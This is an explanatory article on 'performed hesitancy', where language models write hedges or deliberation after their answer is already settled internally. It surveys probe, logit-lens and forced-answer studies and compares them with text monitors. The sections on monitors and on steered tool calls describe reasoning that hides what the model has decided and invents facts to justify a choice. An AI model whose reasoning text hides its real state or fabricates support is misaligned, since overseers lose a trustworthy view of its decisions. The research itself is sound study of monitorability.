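# Performed hesitancy in language models: hedging and deliberation after the answer is settled

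## How a model's answer, its reasoning text and its hedges can come apart

Performed hesitancy is hedging or deliberation that a language model writes even though its answer is settled and its internal confidence is high. A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their output often includes phrases like "perhaps", "wait" and "let me double-check". People usually write these phrases to report a doubt, but a model may write them either because it is uncertain about the answer or because they are common in that kind of text. The words look the same in both cases. The computation behind them can differ, and researchers who have the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) can inspect it.

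### One token at a time

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cuts can look odd: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list at a given token and layer is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying such internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

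$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, never from later ones. The MLP part, a small network of its own, transforms what is already there at each token. Both add to the hidden state and neither replaces it, so something that an early layer worked out can persist to the last.

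After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run can use the hidden states of every earlier token, which are computed from the weights and the text so far and may hold information that the text doesn't yet state.

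A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain first, usually between markers that open and close the "thinking" part. Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, and they give the reward largely for correct final answers. This favors chains that help the model reach a correct answer, but it doesn't directly require the chain to describe how the model got there or how sure it was along the way.

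### Three quantities and a quiz question

An imaginary reasoning model is asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Mars. Its chain of thought begins, "The gas giants spin fastest. Jupiter and Saturn both turn in about ten hours. Wait, perhaps it is Saturn; let me double-check."

Now stop the model there and make it give a letter at once. Say the next-token probabilities are 0.752 for B, 0.032 for C and 0.008 each for A and D, with the remaining 0.2 scattered over tokens that are not option letters. A common way to get a confidence from this, which Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, use for multiple-choice questions, is to keep only the valid options and rescale:

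$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}$$

That gives B a probability of 0.94, C 0.04, and A and D 0.01 each. The model would therefore answer B now, with an internal confidence of 0.94. The third quantity is the text's decisiveness, which is how sure the writer sounds to readers on a scale from 0 to 1. If readers of "perhaps it is Saturn; let me double-check" judge the writer to be about 50% sure of the answer, the text has a decisiveness of 0.50, far below the model's internal confidence.

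The three can combine in other ways:

| Answer now | Internal confidence | Decisiveness of the text | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, Jupiter (right) | 0.94 | 0.50 | Possible performed hesitancy |
| B, Jupiter (right) | 0.48 | 0.50 | The doubt fits the computation |
| B, Jupiter (right) | 0.48 | 0.95 | The text sounds surer than the model is |
| C, Saturn (wrong) | 0.94 | 0.50 | Possible performed hesitancy, about a mistake |

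The last row is included because the definition does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Calibration usually compares confidence with how often answers are right, whereas faithful calibration compares how sure the text sounds with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The first row includes the word "possible" because a single reading cannot establish that the answer is settled, since the same model might answer C three sentences later.

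Token probability is only one estimate of internal confidence. Another comes from asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often each answer appears. If nineteen of the twenty answers are "Jupiter", the estimate is 0.95. A third comes directly from the model's hidden states. Stated confidence, as in "I am 70% sure", is part of the model's outward expression of confidence, because the model writes that number token by token like any other text. Terranova and colleagues therefore treat token probability, repeated sampling, the stated number and the hedge as four separate signals, which may disagree.

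### Reading an answer before the model writes it

The most direct method is to force the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut each chain of thought after every sentence, and once before the first. Each time, they replaced the original with the shortened chain and asked for an answer. With reasoning models, researchers usually end the reasoning themselves. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker that ends the thinking, followed by the opening of an answer field, so that the next token was almost certain to be a letter.

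In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) turn these readings into a curve by recording the probability of the most likely next token after each cut. In the quiz example, that might be 0.25 with no reasoning, 0.30 after the first sentence, 0.72 after the second, and 0.75 from the third onward (the figure for B before rescaling). Their threshold is halfway between the first and last values, here 0.50. A step at or below the threshold counts as "no-guess". A step above it counts as "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the final one and "mid-guess" if it doesn't. The largest jump marks the commitment boundary, after which the forced answer stays the same as the final one. In the example, the boundary is at the second sentence, before "Wait, perhaps it is Saturn".

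Forced answering is imperfect because cutting the chain short leaves the model with a text it would not have written. The model also processes several more tokens between the cut and the answer letter, which gives it a little room to work out something the chain had not yet reached.

The logit lens converts a single token's hidden state at intermediate layers into word probabilities. It does this by applying the unembedding step, $W_U h_\ell$, which normally runs only after the last layer. Lincroft and colleagues show that the hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. A word that ranks high in a middle layer may be gone by the last one, and middle layers need not store information in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode. A variant, the tuned lens, fits a correction for each layer to deal with the format. The lens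 has a more basic limit for reasoning text because it estimates the next word. After "Wait", that is probably a comma, whatever the hidden state contains about Jupiter.

A probe gets around this because the researcher chooses what it reads. It is a small classifier, in the simplest case

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

with one row of $W$ for each answer option. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, store the hidden states from partway through the chains, label each with the answer that the model eventually gave, and adjust $W$ and $b$ until the predictions match the labels. Then they test the probe on questions that it has not seen. The labels matter here: a probe for the model's final answer must learn "Saturn" wherever the model ended on Saturn, even though Jupiter is right. The method is old by the standards of the field. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers*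 (2021) traces it to 2015, when researchers read grammatical properties off word vectors, and Alain and Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden state contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established, and Barez and colleagues explain that a hidden state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can also compute some of the information itself rather than read it from the hidden state. One check is to train an identical probe on random labels and see whether it also appears to succeed.

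An ordinary probe reads one token at a time, and in a chain of several thousand tokens the state at a comma may hold very little about the answer. Averaging over all tokens is possible but drowns a few informative ones in the rest. An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It gives each hidden state $h_t$ a score, its product with a learned list of numbers $q$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

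$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad \text{pooled state} = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

A linear classifier then reads the pooled state. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the pooled state comes almost entirely from the third token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses pooling because each hidden state contains some context from earlier tokens, but in compressed form, and pooling recovers signal that no single position keeps. The write-up *attention probes*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, traces the method's earliest use to 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues. Later versions, such as the one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), use several sets of weights in parallel. Boppana and colleagues train their probe on reasoning chains cut at random points so that it works at any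 stage of the reasoning.

All four methods need to be compared with what a reader could tell from the text alone. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues give the unfinished reasoning text to a second language model, a text monitor, and ask which answer the first model is heading for. The monitor is told not to solve the question itself and may reply that the text does not yet show an answer. If a probe predicts "Jupiter" with high confidence while the monitor finds no answer in the text, the hidden states contain an answer that the text does not yet show.

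### Hedges for a user, deliberation in a chain

"Displayed uncertainty" covers two different kinds of writing. The first is the hedge in an answer addressed to a user, such as "I think", "probably", "I could be mistaken" or "my tentative answer is". These are among the expressions that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a model pick out of answers. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later described hedges as a way for speakers to signal how far they commit themselves to a statement's truth. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 80%, so Terranova and colleagues represent each expression by a range of probabilities.

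The second kind is deliberation inside the chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues sort its typical moments into three types: backtracking ("Actually", "No, that's wrong"), realization ("Oh", "I see now") and reconsideration ("Hmm", "Let me reconsider"). Besides qualifying a claim, these phrases mark a check or a change of course, which may or may not affect the answer. The natural test for a hedge is to compare how sure the sentence sounds with how confident the model is. For a "wait", one can also look at whether the forced answer or the probe reading changes afterwards.

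A model's reasoning and its final answer can express different levels of doubt, even within one response. The reasoning can go back and forth for a page before the model answers "Jupiter" without a hedge. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that includes unanswerable questions about videos, has a category for cases where the reasoning expresses doubt but the final output leaves it out. In principle, the reverse can also happen, with a model reasoning straight to Jupiter and then answering "I believe it may be Jupiter".

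### The argument in four premises

The case that models perform hesitancy rests on four premises:

1. The answer is readable early. Forced answering, a probe or a similar method recovers the final answer well before the model writes it.
2. What the method reads is settled. Further reasoning no longer changes it.
3. The text meanwhile shows doubt.
4. That doubt does not track internal confidence.

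Each can fail while the others hold, so the sections below test them in turn. An answer read early may be only a good guess. If the imaginary model is asked for a letter before it has reasoned at all, it may well produce B, as it might on most easy questions, without having decided anything. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the model can give the right answer when asked at some point and whether the answer stays right at every later point. Even the second test may be too lenient or measure the wrong thing, and what counts as evidence of a settled answer is in dispute. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) denies that a readable candidate answer is enough, and *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that an early query can make the model give an answer that its reasoning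 has not yet reached.

The third premise is easy to overlook because several related terms do not require it. Lanham and colleagues use "post-hoc reasoning" for reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is established. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the commitment boundary "epiphenomenal" because they leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Boppana and colleagues call a chain "performative" when it continues step by step without disclosing that the model is already confident. Goodfire's plain-language account of the same work, *Reasoning Theater*, adds that the word is not meant to ascribe deception. All three terms would cover a chain that recites the lengths of planetary days after the answer is fixed, even if it shows no sign of hesitation.

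The fourth premise separates performance from an honest report, and it doesn't follow from the answer being settled. Suppose the model gives Jupiter a probability of 0.48 and Saturn 0.44 from the first sentence to the last. More text doesn't change its answer, yet "perhaps" is still the right word. One striking example can't prove the premise either, because tracking depends on frequencies over many questions. Suppose "wait" appears in 30 of 50 chains in which the model is highly confident and in 45 of 50 in which it is not. A reader who sees the word should then raise the probability that confidence is low from 50% to 60%. The word still carries some information, even though 30 of the 75 chains that contain it come from a highly confident model.

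## Reading the answer early on exam questions

The first premise is that a method can recover the final answer well before the model writes it. Most tests of this premise use multiple-choice exams, because the answer is a single letter and the alternatives are known in advance. The earliest such test, by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, predates reasoning models. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model for each question on eight exams, and counted how often a shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one. They summarized each exam by the area over the resulting curve. A value of 0 means the answer was the same at every cut, and a larger value means later sentences changed it more often.

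The value varied widely across exams. It was 0.02 on ARC Easy (grade-school science questions), 0.12 on MMLU (57 school and university subjects), and 0.44 on AQuA (algebra word problems). Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three easiest exams and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

Part of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. On ARC Easy the model scored 96% both with and without a chain of thought, and two sets of answers that are each 96% right must coincide on at least 92% of the questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes that such agreement shows unfaithful reasoning, and proposes dividing the raw agreement rate by a normalizing term. The objection matters less for the first premise, because if the model knows the answer, the answer is readable early, whatever one calls the reasoning that follows. Accuracy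 also doesn't fully explain how often the answers agree. On LogiQA, a logic exam, reasoning raised the score by only one point, yet it changed answers more often than on any other exam except AQuA.

Lanham and colleagues also compared model sizes. On seven of the eight exams, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where they could set the difficulty, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and easier sums.

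This work provides limited evidence about hesitancy because its chains averaged four sentences, leaving little room for a "wait". The researchers also had no separate view of the model's internal process, which they name as a key limitation. Studies from 2026 use reasoning models with far longer chains, and several also read hidden states.

### Probe, forced answer and monitor compared

Boppana and colleagues tested two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two exams with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and they used 5,280 of its questions, most of which can be answered by recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps. The researchers trained one attention probe per layer on MMLU chains, tested the probes on 528 unseen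 MMLU questions, and then applied them to GPQA without retraining. Their text monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probes, the forced answer and the monitor to predict the letter that the model would eventually give, right or wrong.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted that letter far better than chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. R1's best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. Even so, the early predictions on R1's GPQA chains were not pure guesswork. At the start, the probe and the forced answer were wrong together about 40% of the time, whereas two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time.

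Some gap at the start is unavoidable. Before the model has written anything, a monitor has nothing to read, so whenever the model knows the answer from the question alone, the monitor will be behind. What matters is how the gap develops as the text grows, and the *performativity rate* measures this. Boppana and colleagues plot each method's accuracy against position in the chain, smooth the curves, and compare their slopes in steps of 5% of the chain's length:

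$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|$$

averaged over the steps. Suppose, with straight lines for simplicity, that the monitor's accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.90 over the chain and the probe's from 0.80 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.80 and 0.15, and the rate is 0.65: the text tells the monitor a great deal that the probe could already read. If both rise by 0.60, the rate is 0. The measured rates were:

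| Model and exam | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is about 35 times as high on MMLU as on GPQA for R1, but only about twice as high for GPT-OSS, so the description of GPQA reasoning as genuine fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS. Forced answering shows the same pattern and needs no transfer, so the difference between the models is not just a result of the probe transferring to GPQA less well for GPT-OSS (51% accuracy) than for R1 (68%).

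The rate also misses a constant gap. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor from the first step to the last, the two lines would be parallel and the rate would be 0, although the text would lag behind the hidden state throughout. Boppana and colleagues define performativity more directly in their plain-language account, as the accuracy gap at a given position. That gap depends on how readily the monitor commits to an answer. Its instructions were to treat a review of the options as neutral evidence and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so a monitor that guessed more readily might have narrowed the gap.

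The gap was wide on an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% directly after the prompt. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a Python question from the same exam, the reading for B rose to 90% as R1 considered each option, but at step 38 R1 turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. The MMLU average therefore mixes two kinds of chain. In 215 of 522 R1 chains (41%) and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS chains (24%), the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Those chains contained fewer reconsiderations per step than the rest.

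### How much depends on the probe and the size of the model

The 88% figure depends heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe that reads one token at a time reached only 32%, barely above chance, which suggests that few tokens hold the model's current answer. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, which is evidence that the probe does not work out the answers itself. Training settings also mattered, as the same kind of attention probe stayed at about 25% when the learning rate was too low. A probe's failure to find the answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent. A stronger probe is not always better, though, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* deliberately uses a smaller one to control its capacity.

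Probe accuracy also rose with model size. Boppana and colleagues tested four "distilled" versions of R1, which are smaller Qwen2.5 models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) trained to reason in R1's manner. Average probe accuracy on MMLU was 55% at 1.5 billion weights, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. In the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. The researchers attribute the difference to large models having stored answers that small ones must work out. R1's text also caught up with its probe faster than the smaller models' text did, so the answer can be detectable earlier in a larger model and still appear sooner in its text.

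The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because R1 also differs from its distilled versions in architecture and training. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because the probes' training was unstable. The trend is more believable because Lanham and colleagues had already found it in a single series of models, using a method that needs no probe.

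### Step by step, with the logit lens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, covered more ground: nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, logic, planning and science. Instead of training a probe, they used the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step to read $p_{\text{ans}}$, the probability of the correct answer's token. They then gave every step two yes-or-no labels. The first is "yes" if $p_{\text{ans}}$ exceeds 0.3. The second, $c_t$, is "yes" if the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their score is the share of the $T$ steps on which the labels match:

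$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[p_{\text{ans}}(t) > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

If the lens passes 0.3 at step 2 of a ten-step chain and the text first contains the answer at step 7, the labels differ on steps 2 to 6, so the agreement is 50%. Agreement averaged 61.9% over all models and benchmarks.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The largest type, which they call confabulated steps, covered 58.0% of the mismatches. In these steps, the model has already settled on the answer but keeps writing. On one planning problem, a distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters had a $p_{\text{ans}}$ above 0.8 from the first step and continued for more than 30 steps with text such as "Let me verify by tracing the path".

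The 58.0% figure needs careful interpretation because the definition is looser than the description suggests. A step qualifies if the two labels differ and $p_{\text{ans}}$ changes by less than 0.02, even if $p_{\text{ans}}$ is low. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, compresses its output probabilities, so all 5,880 of its mismatches landed in this category. Excluding Gemma lowers the share only to 56.5%. In a subset of 314 chains, Li and colleagues also confirmed that the lens stayed on the answer during these steps, with an average $p_{\text{ans}}$ of 0.85. But they estimate that 85% of confabulated steps come from chains in which the lens did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did. Many of those steps are hard to interpret as text that delays an answer the model reached much earlier.

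Two experiments tested whether the model needs these steps. In the first, Li and colleagues took 2,088 chains in which only this type of mismatch occurred, cut each at the confabulated step with the highest $p_{\text{ans}}$, and forced the model to answer. The answer was correct 7.8 percentage points more often than after a cut at a random step of the same chain. That comparison overstates the advantage, because a step chosen for its high probability of the correct answer will tend to produce the correct answer. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was 2.8 points. It was about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles, 4.5 on the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, and zero on GPQA and on mathematics.

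The donor-corruption test left the chain whole but replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another question's chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The same replacement at a neighboring or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. So the model relied on the confabulated steps less than on others, though replacing any single step had little effect. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, where corrupting a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

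Another limit is that the lens tracks the *correct* answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probe tracks the letter that the model will give. In the quiz about the shortest day, a model that was sure of the wrong answer, Saturn, from the first sentence would have a low $p_{\text{ans}}$ throughout, as would a model with no idea, so the method cannot detect a settled mistake. The agreement score can also mislead, because if neither the lens nor the text ever reaches the correct answer, their labels match at every step and agreement is 100%.

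This may inflate the scores on hard exams. Agreement on GPQA averaged 0.78 across the nine models, but in a sample of 40 GPQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B at first answered none correctly and Qwen 3.5 9B only 10%. The high agreement therefore may not be evidence of honest reasoning on difficult questions. However, Li and colleagues report higher agreement on correctly answered questions for two of their models, so the effect can't explain the whole pattern.

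On MMLU-Pro, the benchmark closest to Boppana and colleagues' recall exam, four models had an agreement of about 0.9 and the other five had 0.25 or less. This split did not follow model size or training. Qwen2.5, for example, scored 0.90 at 7 billion weights, 0.19 at 14 billion and 0.90 at 32 billion. Such jumps seem to reflect how each model words its answers more than how it reasons. The text also tended to reach the correct answer before the lens did, which is the opposite of what early readability predicts but less surprising for a lens that estimates the next word.

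### Counting changes of answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, returned to the method of 2023 and applied it to reasoning models. The forced answers form a sequence $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, in which $A_0$ comes before any reasoning. The last switch is the last point at which two neighboring answers differ:

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

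with $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. This method follows the model's own choice, so it can register a settled mistake.

For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the headline figures are that the answer changes in only 32% of queries and that the model writes 760 more tokens on average after the last switch. Those averages include search and tool-selection tasks, where answers rarely change. The exam questions alone give a less uniform picture:

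| Questions | Model | Answer never changes | Switches per chain | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 3.6 | 555 (36%) |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | GPT-OSS 20B | 56.1% | 2.2 | 584 (47%) |
| Mathematics, numeric answers | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 7.2 | 847 (43%) |
| Mathematics, numeric answers | GPT-OSS 20B | 9.9% | 13.0 | 824 (40%) |

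The GPT-OSS rows are for its high reasoning setting. On more than half of the multiple-choice questions, the model gave the same letter before any reasoning and after every sentence of reasoning. This happened on one in five mathematics questions for Qwen3-4B and one in ten for GPT-OSS 20B. The token counts appear to cover only the chains that contain a change of answer. Under the formula, a chain without a change should count in full, which would raise the shares well above those in the table.

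In many switches, the forced answer moves to another option for a sentence or two and then returns. Datta and colleagues treat these as noise and also report smoothed figures, which count a switch only if the new answer holds for several sentences. Smoothing cuts Qwen3-4B's average on multiple-choice questions from 3.6 switches to 0.6. But it makes answers look more settled by construction, and a brief move to another option could reflect indecision between the two. The unsmoothed figures are therefore safer for studying hesitancy.

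The same analysis of three harder exams shows that a stable answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the answer never changed in 39% of chains, but only 5% of final answers were correct, so most of the unchanging answers must have been wrong. The answer never changed in 36% of chains on GPQA and in 27% on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

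Datta and colleagues did not compare these readings with the text. They would count an early decision both in a chain that opens with "The answer is B" and then explains why, and in one that weighs all four options for a page. Their counts are therefore evidence about whether the answer is available early, but not about whether the model conceals it or writes as if in doubt.

### Task, model and length of the chain

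The most consistent finding is that the gap between what the researcher can read and what the text has revealed is widest on easy recall questions. Boppana and colleagues measured that gap directly. Lanham and colleagues' science questions and Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice questions fit the pattern, since the model often gives its final answer before reasoning. Li and colleagues' results are the exception. Their lowest agreement, 0.27 on average, came from ProsQA, a planning test that requires the model to trace a path through a chain of made-up categories. Models scored close to zero on ProsQA without a chain of thought and above 94% with one. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a lens reading that puts the answer at the first step. Either the model did nearly all its reasoning in that step, or the lens picked up the answer's name when the model had not yet chosen it.

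Results on mathematics are mixed. In Datta and colleagues' data, few numeric answers held from the start. In *Settle* (2026), which trains models to stop reasoning sooner, 84% to 88% of chains on the MATH-500 problem set reached a correct answer that held at every later reading, typically between a fifth and a third of the way through. The two results are compatible if the model needs some reasoning to find the answer and then writes much more. In the arithmetic tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, however, the answer became stable only near the end of the chain.

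The studies disagree about whether the task or the model determines how early the answer can be read. Li and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks but no detectable differences among the four models they compared. Scalena and colleagues, who tested three model families on four benchmarks, found nearly the opposite. The position of the commitment boundary depended mainly on the model family rather than on task difficulty, and in some configurations up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after it. Boppana and colleagues see an interaction, in which the timing depends on how hard the question is for the particular model.

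Some of this disagreement may come from the unit of measurement. Scalena and colleagues give the boundary as a fraction of the chain's length, so it depends both on when the model finds the answer and on how long it continues afterwards. Suppose two models both reach "Jupiter" after 300 tokens, and one stops at 400 while the other continues to 1,500. The boundary lies at 75% of the first chain and 20% of the second, although both models found the answer at the same point. A model family that habitually writes long chains would then seem to decide early on every task, and the question's difficulty would seem to matter little.

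## Early decisions in tool use, forecasts, refusals and opinions

Exam questions suit experiments that try to read a model's answer early, but people rarely ask an assistant exam questions. They ask it to carry out a task, predict an event, help with something it may refuse, or advise on a disputed matter. The model has no stored answer to most of these requests, so any answer that researchers could read early would have to come from something other than memory.

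### Choosing whether to call a tool

Many assistants can use tools, such as a weather service, by writing a command that another program runs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide before they start to reason whether to call a tool. Each example contained a user's request and a list of tools that might not fit it. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would later call a tool.

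They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tool-call example above a random example without a call, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored over 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark (When2Call and BFCL), and over 0.90 in the fourth. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to almost 1 by the end. The choice predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

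A high score could reflect the prompt alone: if a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe could pick up that mismatch. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Their direction was the difference between the average state before a tool call, $\mu_+$, and the average state before no call, $\mu_-$:

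$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. The researchers steered 100 new examples in each direction, all of which had started with the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, these shares changed:

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
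| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. An unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed no choices at all.

The direction clearly influences the choice. But the researchers added it at every token, including the reasoning tokens, so the changed choices don't show that the choice was settled before reasoning began. With reasoning switched off, adding the same direction changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices. If the choice had been fixed in advance, reasoning should not have made it so much easier to change.

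The reasoning text usually supported the steered decision. Two language models compared each steered chain with the original and sorted it into one of six categories. On When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 of the chains in which steering led Qwen3-4B to call a tool. They classed 53 of these as "confabulated support", in which the model invents facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, the model acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't, while the steered model wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song" and set the volume to 100.

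Steering away from a call produced more visible doubt. For a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe had predicted a call with probability 0.9992. The steered output was nearly three times as long, included doubts about whether the city's name needed a state, and requested more details from the user. The judges found "inflated deliberation", meaning much more hedging or re-evaluation than before, in 37 of the 73 suppressed When2Call chains on which they agreed. Of those 37 chains, 18 ended in a different choice and 19 in the original one, so the extra hedging was almost useless for telling whether the choice had changed. However, the doubt was artificially induced and may have reflected a real conflict between the steering and the prompt.

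### Forecasts before and after reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests models trained to predict news events. The prompt usually includes several news articles, and the model gives a short answer with a probability that it is right. To find out how much was fixed before reasoning, the researchers gave a model with 32 billion weights an empty reasoning block and made it answer immediately. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two question sets from a different source.

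Those rates may understate how much is fixed, because random sampling also changes answers. In a smaller model from the same family, answers given after reasoning matched the most common answer between 30% and 66% of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The 32-billion-parameter model's stated confidence hardly depended on reasoning either. Its average confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 across the main test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

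Reasoning did change the probability of the answer's tokens, concentrating more of it on the leading candidate on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. A forecast can therefore be readable early and still be unreliable. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over candidate answers. "Perhaps" would be an honest hedge in the third with the widest spread, where accuracy was 9% without reasoning and 13% with it, compared with 54% and 56% in the third with the narrowest.

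The study's calibration results come from the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights. A probe learned to predict from its hidden states whether a forecast would turn out to be right. The researchers compared the probe with the stated probability by expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

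where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$. The error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, a gap of 0.23 in that bin. The model's mistake was to state too much confidence, which is the opposite of performed hesitancy.

The probe and the stated probability were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The probe's lower error therefore came from the scale of its numbers, which it had learned from known outcomes, and does not by itself show that the model holds a better estimate than it states. In a related mathematics test with a model trained for calibration, the researchers also adjusted the stated confidence to fit known outcomes, after which its error was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). The evidence from GLM-4.5-Air is stronger because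 the probe had the lower error (0.102 against 0.255) and also ranked forecasts better, even after the researchers removed chains that gave a probability partway through.

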